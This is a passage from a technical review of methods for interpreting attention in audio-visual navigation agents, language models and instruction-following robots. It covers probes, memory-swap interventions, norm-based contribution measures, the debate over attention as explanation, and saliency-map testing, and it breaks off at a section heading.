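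The comparison also leaves out the encoder's previous state, which is part of the past too. If the agent stores most of its information about the past in that state, the measure could rank the image above the working memory even though the agent depends heavily on the past.

Finally, the previous working memory is only one step old. An encoder that relies on it may be using little more than the last image and the last second of sound, which help with noticing movement but not with a chair that went quiet seven steps ago. Dossa and colleagues' probes give more direct evidence about how long information lasts.

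### What the probes recovered

The researchers trained probes on the vision vector, the audio vector and the working memory of the finished agents. Each probe was a two-layer network that predicted either the category of the sounding object (21 categories) or the building scan where the episode took place (56 scans). They used two layers because other researchers had found that linear probes can miss information in a complex network. They tested the probes on the same 150 held-out trajectories they used to compute the average attention weights.

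The results were largely what one would expect. The audio vector was the best predictor of the object's category, and the vision vector was the best predictor of the scene. The vision vector also predicted the category correctly 14 to 37 per cent of the time, compared with about 5 per cent (1 in 21) for guessing. The researchers suggest this is because the target sometimes comes into view.

The lower end of that range is weaker evidence than it seems, because the test trajectories cover only six categories. If these were equally common, a probe that always answered with the same one of the six would score about 17 per cent, and a probe that always gave any other category would score 0. The same applies to the scene, which could be decoded from the audio vectors 6 to 14 per cent of the time, because the test set has only five scenes.

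The most informative result is a plot of how accurately probes recovered the object category from working memory at each step of five trajectories. In both the global workspace agent and the baseline, the probes were reliable while the sound played, but their accuracy dropped abruptly when it stopped. Dossa and colleagues acknowledge that this conflicts with the idea that a global workspace sustains a representation over time.

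The baseline shows the same drop even though its central GRU keeps its old memory directly, so the unusual attention step can't be the whole explanation. Cloning the oracle may have done little to train either agent to retain the category, because the oracle's next move depends on where the object is. An agent walking towards the right spot doesn't need the object's category, such as chair or sink, until it has to decide where to stop.

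A fall in a probe's accuracy also doesn't prove that the information is gone. If most steps in the probe's training data have sound, the probe mainly learns how the working memory represents the category while the sound plays, and the agent might store it in another form afterwards. Training a second probe only on silent steps would test this. The category might also survive in the audio encoder's state, which the researchers probed only on average, not step by step. The agent could then still use it, since the vision queries attend mostly to audio.

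The probes tested for the object's category and the scene, but not for the sound's direction or distance or the agent's own recent turns, so the agent may also retain that information. Any of these could be enough to choose a door. Zeng and colleagues' experiment doesn't separate them either, because its perfect readout supplied category, direction and distance together.

Recurrent memory can hold spatial information of this kind. *Emergence of Maps in the Memories of Blind Navigation Agents* (2023) describes agents that navigate unfamiliar buildings without images. The researchers could decode maps of the surrounding free space from the agents' memories. They also transplanted the memory of an agent that had finished its route into a second blind agent, which then navigated between the same two points far better than it did without the transplant. Blind agents have to remember much more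 than sighted ones, so the navigator, which can see, may store far less spatial information. The probes used on the navigator did not test for this information.

The evidence supports a narrower claim than "the agent relies on memory". The encoders receive the working memory at every step and may give it more influence than the new image or sound. Once the sound stops, the working memory does not seem to keep the object's category for long in the form it had while the sound played. The agent might still use the past to keep its heading, track its own movement, or remember a direction, but the published measurements don't distinguish between these uses.

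### Cutting or swapping the broadcast

The only agent without the broadcast in Dossa and colleagues' paper is the baseline, which they trained separately. Its results show what an agent can learn with fewer parts, but not whether a trained global workspace agent uses its broadcast. Testing that requires changing the broadcast in the trained agent and observing its behavior. The paper reports no such test.

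The simplest version is to feed the encoders an average vector in place of the working memory from the step at which the sound stops, leaving everything else unchanged. Phua (2025), in *Can We Test Consciousness Theories on AI?*, did something similar with a much simpler agent, also trained by imitating an oracle, in a small grid world. The agent saw two brief cues, crossed an empty room and had to report each cue when a signal asked for it. With all four slots of its workspace working, it got both reports right in 99.5 per cent of episodes, compared with 28.1 per cent with two slots and 0 with none.

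Phua routed the cues only through the workspace, so the total failure at zero slots follows from the architecture. In the navigator, sound also reaches later steps through the audio encoder's own state, so cutting the broadcast could reduce performance only slightly even if the navigator normally relies on it in part.

He and Wu found this in their question-answering networks. They gave two models a second route between the modules and trained them with the workspace switched off half the time, so that either route could support the answers. Setting the workspace to zero then reduced the number of correct answers out of 512 by only 22 and 6. When they replaced the message in the workspace with one from another input, 76 and 134 answers changed to the one that combined the new message with the receiver's own records. Random noise of the same size produced only 3 and 2 such changes, so the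 models were using the workspace even though they could manage without it.

Cutting a connection can also exaggerate how much a model depends on it. With the workspace off, He and Wu's main models, which had no second route, answered only 21 to 27 per cent of the questions that needed both modules. The receiving module's own records would have been enough to get 46 to 53 per cent right. The lost information therefore explains only part of the drop, and the rest comes from how the models behave without a message. A navigator that walks into walls after a cut might likewise be reacting to an unfamiliar input.

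Swapping avoids some of these problems, because the agent receives a realistic working memory with the wrong content. *Memory That Changes Action Is Not Memory That Guides It* (2026) reports such a test on robot policies. The experiment kept the current input fixed and replaced each policy's stored history with one from a donor episode that had the opposite target. Success fell to 0 out of 48 for each policy, and in all 48 runs the robot went for the donor episode's target. The control replaced a history with the policy's own. A pair of recorded paths illustrates how a robot's movement can change while its choice of target stays the same. The test for the navigator should therefore measure which door the agent takes, because a change in its step-by-step actions would be too weak a sign that memory guides its choice.

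For the navigator, this test would have to separate the routes by which the past could affect its choice. The previous working memory enters each step through the encoders, the attention query, and the attention key with its value. A researcher could substitute a donor's working memory at one of these places and leave the agent's own at the others. If swapping only the encoders' copy sent the agent through the donor's door, the broadcast would be carrying the direction. If that swap had no effect but replacing the audio encoder's own state sent the agent through the donor's door, the direction would be in that encoder. If no swap changed the choice, the agent would probably be finding its way by what it could see.

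He and Wu's results suggest that routes can be separated in this way. After transplanting a message, they restored only the queries that the receiving module used to search its records, and the original answer came back in 2,047 of 2,048 cases. This showed that the message had its effect by changing what the module looked up. *Embodied World Models Emerge from Navigational Task in Open-Ended Environments* (2025) describes a finer-grained intervention on a recurrent navigator, in which the researchers insert a chosen memory state and randomize the dimensions they consider unimportant. Applying this to the audio-visual agent could show whether a few components are enough to carry a direction.

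These swaps would need a noise control, because even small disturbances can disrupt a workspace. In Phua's workspace agent, random noise with a standard deviation of 0.04, about 4 per cent of the size of the normal signal, lowered the accuracy of the reports from 100 to 75 per cent. A navigator that gets lost after a swap may therefore only have been disturbed, but if it heads for the donor's target, it has used the donor's information.

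A swap one step after the sound stops would test whether the agent carries a direction at all, and a swap ten steps later would test whether it still depends on that direction. The researchers would also have to test the agents from each training seed separately, because some may keep the direction in the broadcast and others in the audio encoder.

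## From attention weights to contributions: norm-based measures

Swapping memories requires a running simulator and many extra episodes. Norm-based measures need less computation because they use numbers that the attention step already produces. A source's effect on the output depends on its value vector as well as its weight, so researchers can multiply the weight by the vector's length. Language researchers developed this approach on BERT, a transformer that Google released in 2018 and trained to fill in missing words.

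### A token with large weights and little effect

BERT's input format marks the end of each passage with a separator token, which has no content of its own. In *What Does BERT Look At?*, Clark, Khandelwal and colleagues (2019) recorded BERT's attention weights over 1,000 Wikipedia segments, most of them 128 tokens long with two separators each. If attention were spread evenly, the two separators together would get about 1/64 of the weight, but in layers 6 to 10 they got more than half.

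The separators don't seem to collect a summary of the passage for other heads to read, because more than 90 per cent of their own attention went to themselves and each other rather than to the passage. Clark and colleagues suggested instead that a head puts its weight on the separator when the head's function doesn't apply to the current word. In one head, for example, direct objects attend to their verbs, while words that aren't nouns attend mostly to the separator. If so, the separator serves the same purpose as the navigator's null input, though nobody designed it to.

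They tested this by calculating how much a small change in each weight would change BERT's error at predicting missing words. From layer 5 onwards, where the separators start to draw a lot of attention, changing their weights would have had very little effect.

### Weight times length

Kobayashi and colleagues explained this by splitting a head's output into one vector per source. In a transformer, the weighted sum of value vectors passes through one more matrix, $W^O$, before it joins the rest of the network. Multiplying a sum by a matrix gives the same result as multiplying each term and then adding, so

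$$y=\Big(\sum_j \alpha_j\,v(x_j)\Big)W^O=\sum_j \alpha_j f(x_j),\qquad f(x)=(xW^V+b^V)\,W^O$$

where $x_j$ is the vector for source $j$, and $W^V$ and $b^V$ are the learned numbers that turn it into a value vector. Each source adds the vector $\alpha_j f(x_j)$ to the output. The norm-based measure is the length of that vector, $\lVert\alpha_j f(x_j)\rVert=\alpha_j\lVert f(x_j)\rVert$.

| Source | Weight | Length of $f(x)$ | Weight × length | Share of total |
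|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.06 | 9% |
| B | 0.3 | 1 | 0.30 | 45% |
| C | 0.1 | 3 | 0.30 | 45% |

Source A has the largest weight but the smallest contribution. The same arithmetic explains Clark and colleagues' result. A small change in a weight has an effect proportional to the length of the vector it scales, so if the separator's vector is short, changing its weight does little.

In BERT, the length of $f(x)$ typically differs from the head's average by about 22 per cent. In the head where lengths varied most, the longest vector was about 13 times as long as the shortest. For separators, weight and length had a rank correlation of −0.69, so heads that gave separators more weight tended to give them shorter vectors. For ordinary tokens the correlation was −0.06. When Kobayashi and colleagues multiplied weight by length, the separators' contribution was small.

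Rarer words also tended to have longer vectors. The rank correlation with rarity was 0.75 for vector length and 0.06 for attention weight. BERT therefore reduces the contribution of words like "the" mostly by giving them short vectors, which a heat map of weights doesn't show.

Kobayashi and colleagues also trained five copies of a German-to-English translation system, used its attention to match each English word with its German counterpart, and measured the error rate against a reference alignment. The best layer had an error rate of 29.8 when they picked the German word with the largest weight, and 25.0 when they picked the one with the largest product of weight and length. Two word-alignment programs had error rates of 28.4 and 21.0.

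When the researchers matched German words to the English word the system had just read, the layer with the largest average contributions was also the best layer, so a researcher could have chosen it without seeing the reference. But when they matched German words to the English word the system was about to write, the layer with the largest contributions had an error rate of 83.0, compared with 62.9 for the average layer, so large contributions are not always useful. The alignment test also compares attention with human judgement, so it tests whether the explanation is plausible rather than faithful.

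### Contributions that cancel

Two long vectors that point in opposite directions cancel when the network adds them. Suppose three sources contribute (0.3, 0), (−0.25, 0) and (0, 0.3). Their lengths are similar, but the sum is (0.05, 0.3), which consists almost entirely of the third vector. Projection takes direction into account. It measures how far each contribution extends along the output, as a fraction of the output's length:

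$$c_j=\frac{\langle o,\;\alpha_j \tilde v_j\rangle}{\lVert o\rVert^2}=\alpha_j\cdot\frac{\lVert\tilde v_j\rVert}{\lVert o\rVert}\cdot\cos(o,\tilde v_j)$$

Here $o$ is the output, $\tilde v_j$ is the transformed vector $f(x_j)$, and angle brackets denote a dot product. The cosine is 1 when the two vectors point the same way, 0 when they are at right angles and −1 when they are opposed. The shares sum to 1 by construction, but some can be negative.

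| Contribution | Length | Share by length | Share by projection |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0.3, 0) | 0.30 | 35% | 16% |
| (−0.25, 0) | 0.25 | 29% | −14% |
| (0, 0.3) | 0.30 | 35% | 97% |

Cunningham and Muça Cirone proposed this formula in *Contribution Weights* (June 2026) and tested it on four language models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. They scored each token by its average contribution to later positions, then set the value vectors of the highest-scoring or lowest-scoring tokens to zero in every layer. A good measure should give high scores to tokens whose removal makes the model much worse at predicting text, and low scores to tokens the model can lose without much harm.

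They compared projection shares with raw weights and with two versions of weight times length. On mathematics word problems, projection did best at both tasks for every model and removal rate, followed by weight times length and then raw weights. The order was much the same on educational web pages, although less clear for DeepSeek-7B. On question-answering tests, using projection shares to choose which tokens to remove also let LLaMA-3.1-8B lose more of them without losing accuracy.

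In these tests, Cunningham and Muça Cirone protected "attention sinks", tokens that collect a lot of weight but carry little meaning, usually the first token of a text. When they allowed sinks to be removed, taking out the tokens with the highest attention weights made the models collapse at once. They interpret this as a failure of attention weights, because the weights pick out tokens with no content. But a good measure should pick out tokens whose removal does damage, and by that standard the collapse counts in favour of the weights. Protecting sinks makes sense for finding the words that matter, but it would be harder to justify for an agent, where the question is what the behaviour depends on.

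Attention sinks can affect a model's predictions. In LLaMA-3.1-8B, the first token gets 0.708 of the attention on average but makes 0.142 of the contribution. Its value vector is short and points slightly away from those of the other tokens, with an average cosine of about −0.2. When Cunningham and Muça Cirone gradually shrank this vector to zero in the layers with a sink, the model's predictions got steadily worse. They suggest that the sink cancels the small contributions that build up when a head gives a little weight to many tokens. The navigator's null input can't do this because its value vector is zero.

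Correcting for direction can also raise a token's share. In the smaller LLaMA-1B, the first token's share is 0.147 when measured by weight times length and 0.243 when measured by projection.

Projection shares don't measure the effect of removing a source either. In the example with three vectors, deleting (0.3, 0) changes the output from (0.05, 0.3) to (−0.25, 0.3), a change of length 0.3. Deleting (0, 0.3) changes the output by the same length, although the projection shares of the two vectors are 16 and 97 per cent. If the other weights stay the same, removing a contribution moves the output by exactly that contribution's length. Length is therefore better for measuring the effect of a deletion, while projection is better for describing how the contributions add up to the actual output. Projection shares also become unstable when the output is nearly zero. For example, contributions of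 (0.3, 0) and (−0.29, 0) have shares of 3,000 and −2,900 per cent.

*Toward a Theoretical Understanding of Transformer Attention* (2026) includes the simplest case of moving weight between sources. If source 1 gains weight $\delta$ and source 2 loses the same amount, the output moves by $\delta(v_1-v_2)$, so it doesn't change if the two value vectors are equal. This could matter for the navigator, whose vision and audio encoders both read the same working memory. If their value vectors have become similar, agents from different training seeds could split their weight between vision and audio quite differently and still compute nearly the same output.

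### Residual connections, normalisation and depth

A transformer layer does more than attend. A residual connection adds each token's incoming vector to the attention output, so the token keeps much of what it had. Layer normalisation then subtracts the average of the vector's components and divides by their standard deviation. Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2021), in *Incorporating Residual and Normalization Layers into Analysis of Masked Language Models*, extended the norm-based measure to both steps. Residual connections are already sums. Normalisation also splits into one piece per token, because every piece has the same divisor:

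$$\text{piece}_j=\frac{y_j-m(y_j)}{s(y)}\odot\gamma$$

Here $y_j$ is token $j$'s part of the vector entering normalisation, $m$ is the average of its components, $s(y)$ is the standard deviation of the whole vector and $\gamma$ is a learned scale. The pieces add up exactly to the layer's output, apart from a learned constant. But a token that makes the whole vector larger also shrinks every other token's piece through $s(y)$, and the split does not count this effect in that token's contribution.

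The researchers then calculated how much of each token's new vector came from other tokens rather than from the token itself. They give these averages for the standard-sized BERT:

| Measure | Share from other tokens |
|---|---|
| Attention weights | 97.1% |
| Weight × length | 85.2% |
| Attention weights, assuming the residual connection supplies half | 48.6% |
| Weight × length, with the residual connection | 22.3% |
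| Weight × length, with the residual connection and normalisation | 18.8% |

The assumption in the third row comes from attention rollout. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) describes this method as multiplying the matrices $(A+I)/2$ across layers, where $A$ holds a layer's attention weights and $I$ represents the token's own vector. The formula gives the two terms equal weight, but in BERT the residual connection supplies far more than half. The share from other tokens also varied from 1.3 to 61.3 per cent across tokens and layers, so no fixed fraction would fit all of them.

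Small shares still add up over many layers. If each of BERT's 12 layers took 18.8 per cent of a token's vector from other tokens, and the remaining shares multiplied, about 8 per cent of the final vector would have stayed with that token throughout. Under rollout's assumption, it would be about 0.03 per cent. Both figures are rough, partly because vector lengths don't simply multiply and partly because the analysis leaves out each layer's feed-forward network, which transforms every token's vector separately.

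A vector in a late layer no longer represents only the token it is labeled with. The original token may still be recognizable, and researchers have identified the input word from BERT's internal vectors, especially in the earlier layers. But most of the vector has been mixed with information from other tokens. In a robot policy that processes image patches and instruction words together, a late-layer contribution from the instruction tokens may therefore carry information about the image. *In Transformer We Trust?* (2026) describes how, as a result, attention in deeper layers spreads out and becomes hard to trace to particular inputs.

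Relevance propagation is meant to avoid this by passing the final score backwards through the attention and feed-forward parts of each layer. According to *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, it keeps the total constant from layer to layer.

### The dispute over attention as explanation

Norm-based measures appeared during a debate over whether attention weights explain a model's output. Jain and Wallace reasoned that if they do, the weights should agree with other measures of importance, and changing the weights should change the output. They tested this on networks that classified texts, answered questions and judged whether one sentence follows from another.

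Jain and Wallace compared the ranking of words by attention with the ranking by gradient, which estimates how much the output would change if a word changed slightly. A correlation of 1 means identical rankings. For film reviews, the average correlation was about 0.37 when a recurrent network read the text before the attention step, and about 0.65 when the network processed each word separately. On questions that required combining two facts, the figures were 0.17 and 0.84. They suspected that the recurrent layer lowered the correlation, because each of its vectors can contain information from any word in the text.

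In the other test, they changed only the weights. In one negative film review, the original weights highlighted "waste". They found weights that highlighted "was" instead and gave the same score of 0.01, where 0 is fully negative. Shuffling the weights at random typically moved the score by only 0.006. For many texts in every dataset, they found very different weights that gave nearly the same output. The main exception was medical records of patients with diabetes, where a few words determine the answer and moving attention away from them changed the prediction.

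Serrano and Smith (2019), in *Is Attention Interpretable?*, tested text classifiers, mainly ones with GRU encoders, by setting individual attention weights to zero, rescaling the rest to sum to 1 and checking whether the decision changed. Removing the item with the largest weight usually affected the output more than removing a random item, so the weights carried information. But in 84 to 90 per cent of the test cases, depending on the dataset, neither removal changed the decision. When they removed items one after another, the decision usually changed after fewer removals if they ranked the items by gradient rather than by attention.

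Serrano and Smith then varied the encoder before the attention step. With a GRU, they often had to remove a large fraction of the items before the decision changed. With an encoder that let each word see only two neighbours on either side, the decision changed after far fewer removals. With no encoder, it changed after fewer still, and attention ranked items about as well as the gradient did. They concluded that the GRU had spread the evidence over many vectors, so a weight on one vector doesn't correspond neatly to the original word. The navigator also has a GRU before its attention step, but its GRU spreads information over time.

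Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, accepted the evidence of weak correlations but objected to the substituted weights. A trained network computes its weights with a component trained alongside the rest of the network. Jain and Wallace had bypassed that component, either shuffling the weights at random or running an automated search for new ones separately for each text. A film review has about 179 words, so alternatives are unsurprising when about 179 weights can be adjusted and only one score must stay constant. Wiegreffe and Pinter argued that "existence does not entail exclusivity", meaning that finding another explanation doesn't make the first one false.

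*Attention is not not Explanation* proposes four tests. The simplest is to train a model with all attention weights fixed at the same value. On a news-topic task, this lowered the F1 score, which balances missed cases against false alarms, only from 0.964 to 0.960. Learned attention weights can't explain much about a model that does almost as well without them. On a diabetes task, the score fell from 0.775 to 0.706, so the learned weights improved performance there.

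They also trained eight copies of a model from different random seeds to measure how much the attention weights vary with the seed alone. The weights were mostly similar across seeds on short film reviews but varied widely on records of patients without diabetes, so finding alternative weights for those records doesn't prove much.

For the third test, they trained whole models to imitate the original's predictions while attending as differently as possible. They found such models, but the attention weights usually differed less from the original's than those Jain and Wallace had found separately for each text.

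The last test gave the weights to a simpler model that looked at each word separately. These are its F1 scores:

| Source of the weights | Diabetes | Film reviews |
|---|---|---|
| Equal weights | 0.404 | 0.863 |
| Learned by the simple model itself | 0.699 | 0.888 |
| Taken from the recurrent model | 0.753 | 0.905 |
| Taken from a model trained to attend differently | 0.503 | 0.700 |

The recurrent model's weights were the most useful to the separate model that learned from them, so they contained information about which words matter. This does not show that the recurrent model relied on those words, because the weights could have helped the separate model even if the recurrent model got its answer another way.

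The argument has since moved towards intervention. *Attention Degradation, Function Token Anchoring, and the Limits of Attention-Based Intervention* (2026) still describes the question as contested, and notes that the early studies mostly used classifiers. It tests language models by moving 16 to 24 per cent of the attention and checking whether behaviour changes in the predicted direction. Kadem and Zheng conclude that attention gives a partial signal that needs testing by intervention. They add that such tests can mislead when two components do the same job, because removing either one alone has little effect, and both look unimportant until someone removes them together.

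A researcher could easily adapt Wiegreffe and Pinter's simplest test to the navigator by training it with every attention weight fixed at 0.25 and the global broadcast left in place. If the navigator still succeeded in about 80 per cent of episodes, its success would depend little on the learned weights.

### Measuring contributions in the navigator

The navigator's attention step has only four sources, so each source's contribution is easy to calculate. For each of the three queries, a researcher would record the weight on vision, audio, memory and the null input, multiply each weight by the corresponding value vector, and measure the length of the resulting vector. *Entropy- and Distance-Based Predictors From GPT-2 Attention Patterns Predict Reading Times* (Oh and Schuler, 2022) divides each length by the total, which gives shares that can be compared with attention weights. Measures built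 from these shares predicted how long people spend reading each word better than measures built from raw weights.

In the worked example that introduced the attention formula, the value vectors were (1, 0) for vision, (0, 2) for audio and (3, 3) for memory. The shares come out as follows:

| Source | Attention weight | Share by length | Share by projection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vision | 67% | 43% | 43% |
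| Audio | 24% | 32% | 26% |
| Memory | 9% | 25% | 32% |

Memory goes from a minor source to supplying about a third of the output. In the trained navigator, low weights on memory could likewise understate its contribution if memory's value vectors are long. Dossa and colleagues averaged the weights but did not publish the lengths of the value vectors.

The null input needs separate treatment because it contributes nothing, whatever its weight. Adding it to the example reduces the weights of the other three sources by the same proportion, which leaves their shares unchanged but makes the output about 8 per cent shorter. If the null input took 93 per cent of the weight, the shares would still be the same, although the output would be close to zero. Reports of shares should therefore always include the length of the output.

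The shares need to be calculated separately for steps with and without sound, because the weights may change when the sound stops. They also need to be calculated separately for each agent, because agents trained with different seeds differ. Each of the three results enters the central GRU in a different place, so a share describes what the GRU receives. The GRU's gates may still discard most of that before the agent chooses an action.

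None of these measures separates the sources of information within the vision vector. If that vector is 70 per cent memory, as in the invented mixture used earlier, both weight times length and projection count all of it as vision. Correcting the weights this way can even make the label more misleading. If the vision encoder retains the direction of a sound and its vector grows longer as a result, the share for "vision" rises because the agent is remembering more.

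Vision's contribution can be split one step further back, because a GRU's new state is the sum of a part kept from the previous step and a part from the candidate. Multiplying each part by the value matrix $V$ gives its contribution. In the earlier GRU example, the kept part contributes 0.72 and the candidate's part −0.02, for a total of 0.70. Repeating the split at earlier steps would show how much of the vision vector dates from before the sound stopped.

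Even this split would undercount memory, because some of it also enters through the candidate. It would also miss the influence of the gates. For example, an image of a blank wall might cause the encoder to keep its old state, but the split would attribute the result entirely to the past.

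## Agents whose attention covers memory, instructions or robot state directly

The navigator's attention weights are hard to interpret partly because the vectors labelled vision and audio may also contain memory. Other embodied agents represent a non-visual source separately in the attention step, such as an object's name, a written instruction, a summary of the route so far, or a robot's joint positions. This makes the source easier to see in a chart, but the weights still need checking because a source can supply the query, the key or both.

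### Three maps over one image

In *Visual Navigation with Spatial Attention*, Mayo, Hazan and Tal (2021) trained an agent to find a named object, such as a toaster, in simulated homes. The agent receives one camera image per step and succeeds if it signals that it has finished while the object is in view and within 1 m. A convolutional network converts the image into a grid of vectors, one per region. The agent then computes three attention maps over these regions. The query for one map comes from the target's name, another from the agent's action probabilities at the previous step, and the third from the state of a long short-term memory (LSTM), a recurrent cell similar to a GRU.

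To make each map, the agent takes the cosine similarity $\phi$ between the query and every region and applies a softmax. It then fuses the target map $p_g$, the action map $p_a$ and the memory map $p_m$:

$$p(i)\;\propto\;p_g(i)^{\beta_g}\,p_a(i)^{\beta_a}\,p_m(i)^{\beta_m}$$

The agent computes the three exponents from its LSTM state at every step, so the balance between the maps can change during an episode. Because each map is already a softmax, the fusion amounts to adding weighted similarities before a single softmax:

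$$p(i)=\text{softmax}\big(\beta_g\phi_g(i)+\beta_a\phi_a(i)+\beta_m\phi_m(i)\big)$$

Finally, the agent multiplies each region's vector by its fused weight and passes on the whole grid, which preserves each region's position in the image for the later layers.

Memory is used here only as a query, so the exponent on the memory map describes how strongly memory affects where the agent looks, not how much remembered content is passed on.

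Mayo and colleagues plotted each exponent's share of the total at each step, averaged over the test episodes. These shares don't necessarily show how much the agent relies on the target, the last action and memory, because a large exponent has little effect if its map is nearly flat. For example, leaving the action map aside, the target map might give a doorway and a window similarities of 0.9 and 0.1, with an exponent of 2, while the memory map gives them 0.50 and 0.48, with an exponent of 6. Memory would then have 75 per cent of the total exponent. But if these were the only two regions, the doorway would get 85 per cent of the attention with both maps, 83 per cent without the memory map and 53 per cent without the target map.

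The plot also shows absolute values, so exponents of −6 and 6 look the same, although a negative exponent would push attention away from the regions that memory matches best. The later steps need careful interpretation too, since only the longer episodes contribute to them.

Removing the maps gives a more direct measure. The researchers tested each version on 1,000 episodes and also scored path efficiency, which credits a successful episode in proportion to how close its route was to the shortest one. Long routes are those whose shortest path takes at least five steps.

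| Version | Success | Path efficiency | Success on long routes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full agent | 46.2% | 17.9 | 32.6% |
| No target map | 29.6% | 9.4 | 19.0% |
| No last-action map | 41.0% | 14.4 | 29.6% |
| No memory map | 45.6% | 15.4 | 33.1% |
| All exponents fixed at 1 | 38.8% | 13.9 | 26.4% |

Removing the target map hurt performance the most. The success rate fell by about a third, although the paper describes the drop as about half. Path efficiency did fall by half. In the paper's description of the network, the target's name enters only through this map, so an agent without it may not know what to look for. The drop would then measure the value of knowing the task rather than of attending to the right part of the image.

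Removing the memory map reduced successes by only six in 1,000 episodes, which is well within chance variation, although the agent's routes became less efficient. This doesn't mean that the agent can do without memory, because the LSTM still feeds the layers that choose the action and sets the exponents for the other two maps. The agent also adjusts its network weights as it moves through a building, a method that Mayo and colleagues took from an earlier navigator. Those adjustments are another record of the episode so far, and no attention map covers them.

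Fixing the exponents hurt performance more than removing either the action map or the memory map. One possible reason is that the exponents control the sharpness of the fused map as well as the balance between the maps it combines. Similarities lie between −1 and 1, so with a single map and an exponent of 1, the best region can get at most $e^2$, or about 7.4, times the weight of the worst. Larger exponents let the agent concentrate on one region.

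### An instruction follower with a state token

Mayo and colleagues' agent keeps its memory in a separate recurrent cell, whereas *VLN BERT* (Hong, Wu and colleagues, 2020) puts it inside the transformer. The agent follows written instructions through photographed buildings, for example to leave a bedroom, pass through a kitchen and stop beyond two chairs. At each step it chooses one of the directions it can walk in, or stops. The transformer's input is the instruction tokens, one token for each available view, and one state token. The state token output at each step is fed into the next, so it carries the agent's history.

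The agent's last-layer attention weights are its action probabilities. It averages the state token's scores for the views over all 12 heads and applies a softmax to get the probability of walking in each direction. A weight of 0.8 on the view through the left-hand door is therefore a 0.8 probability of going left. This means the weights can't be irrelevant to the action, whereas the weights in a text classifier can be irrelevant to its output.

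The researchers add a vector of zeros to the list of views as a stop option, and the agent stops when that option gets the highest score. The vector resembles the navigator's null input, except that it doesn't remain zero, because it gathers information from the other tokens as it passes through the layers.

The weights show which view the agent chose, but not why. The reasons lie in the earlier layers, where the view tokens and the state token take in information from the instruction and from each other. Hong and colleagues examined those layers for the fourth step of one route. In the first two layers, the view tokens attended to the whole instruction. From the third to the sixth, they attended more to its middle, which matched the agent's position on the route. After that, they attended mostly to other views, and increasingly to the one the agent chose. In layers seven to nine, some attention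 still went to directions close to the correct one.

The researchers also averaged the last layer's attention to the instruction over a whole validation set, rescaling every instruction to 80 words and every route to 15 steps. As the agent moved, the state token's attention shifted from the start of the instruction to the end. They concluded that the state token records which part of the instruction the agent has completed.

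This pattern has other possible explanations. The instructions describe the route in order, so an agent in a kitchen can find the right sentence by matching what it sees to the word "kitchen", with no record of its progress. A state token that only counted steps would produce much the same average. To distinguish these explanations, a researcher could put the state token from step 2 into step 5 and leave the views unchanged. If attention jumped back to an earlier sentence, the state token would be carrying the agent's place in the instruction. If the agent also walked in a different direction, its decision would depend on the state token.

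Hong and colleagues compared agents trained with different parts, but did not run this test. An agent with a separate LSTM for its memory succeeded in 54.8 per cent of validation episodes in unfamiliar buildings, and one with the state token succeeded in 55.2 per cent. The state token can therefore replace an LSTM, but both agents might be finding their way mostly by matching the current view to the text.

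The attention maps are easier to read in one respect because the agent encodes the instruction once, at the start, and then uses the instruction tokens only as keys and values. These tokens never attend to the images, so attention to the word "kitchen" can't be indirect attention to an image.

### Turning a map into a claim that can fail

Researchers who study game-playing agents had already met this problem with saliency maps, which are heat maps of the parts of an image that most affect a network's output. *Exploratory Not Explanatory* (Atrey, Clary and Jensen, 2019) reviewed 90 papers and found 46 claims about agents' behaviour that were based on such maps. Forty of the claims offered an explanation, and three came with an experiment. Nine of the claims used maps made from attention, and none of them came with an experiment.

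Some of the claims could not be tested. For example, it's unclear what observation would disprove the claim that an agent had noticed a diver on the screen but "misunderstood" it as an enemy. Atrey and colleagues therefore recommend stating such claims in a fixed form that names the salient object, what the agent has learned about it, and the resulting behaviour. The researcher then changes the object in the game itself and checks whether the saliency and the behaviour change as predicted.

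They applied this to Breakout, a game in which a ball knocks out bricks. Saliency is often high around a tunnel that the ball has cut through the bricks, and a popular explanation is that the agent has learned to aim at tunnels. If so, the saliency should follow the tunnel when it moves sideways. The saliency became weaker when they moved the bricks left and stronger when they moved them right, so the tunnel alone could not explain the saliency.

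In Amidar, a maze game, the displayed score was often as salient as the player's own figure. Changing the score at random, or resetting it to zero at intervals, made the agent play worse but hardly changed the saliency on the score. The correlations between changes in saliency and changes in reward were only 0.04 to 0.27. The agent's behaviour did depend on the score, but the saliency map couldn't show how a different score would affect it.

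A claim of the same form can be made about Mayo and colleagues' navigator. In one example, the agent is looking for a toaster. It attends to the refrigerator at step 1, walks towards it, and switches its attention to the toaster when that comes into view at step 22. The researchers explain that a refrigerator is a good clue to a toaster's location. The claim would be that the refrigerator gets high attention because the agent has learned that toasters are usually near refrigerators, and that the agent therefore walks towards the refrigerator when it can't see a toaster. To test this, a researcher would move the refrigerator to the opposite wall and keep the toaster out of sight. If the agent still walked to the same corner, the claim would be wrong.

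The timing of the change matters for agents with memory. Atrey and colleagues tested agents without recurrence and warn that repeated changes would not work well on recurrent agents, which can memorize. If the refrigerator moved at step 11, an agent that had seen it at step 1 might walk towards its old position. Moving it before the episode tests whether the agent uses the refrigerator as a clue, while moving it midway tests whether the agent follows its memory or its current view, a question that could not be answered from the navigator's attention weights.

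Beylier, Selder and colleagues (2025), in *Attention Trajectories as a Diagnostic Axis for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, took up this criticism. By "attention" they mean saliency, not attention weights. They measure each object's share of the total saliency, track it throughout training, and check it against changes in the game. In Breakout, agents trained with DQN or QR-DQN had about 60 per cent of their saliency on the bricks, compared with about 20 per cent for agents trained with A2C or PPO. When the researchers changed the colour of the bricks, the DQN and QR-DQN agents lost nearly all their reward, while the A2C and PPO agents were almost unaffected. Changing the colour of the score display and the wall, which drew little saliency, made no measurable difference to any agent.

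The evidence about the bricks is strong because the saliency shares predicted which agents would fail and the second colour change ruled out a general sensitivity to new colours. The researchers' test of bodily senses is weaker. They trained a simulated arm with muscles to press whichever of four buttons a screen indicated. The agents had more saliency on proprioception, the sense of the body's own position, than on vision. The researchers suspected that the agents had memorized the buttons' positions, so they trained new agents with buttons that moved by up to 10 cm. These agents had significantly more saliency on the buttons.

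But the new agents had also learned the task poorly, scoring −4.5 on average compared with 76.4 for the agents with fixed buttons, so the two groups differ in skill as well as in what they look at. Moving the buttons for an agent trained with fixed ones would be a more direct test, since an agent that had memorized the positions would reach for the old positions.

### How much attention the robot's own state gets

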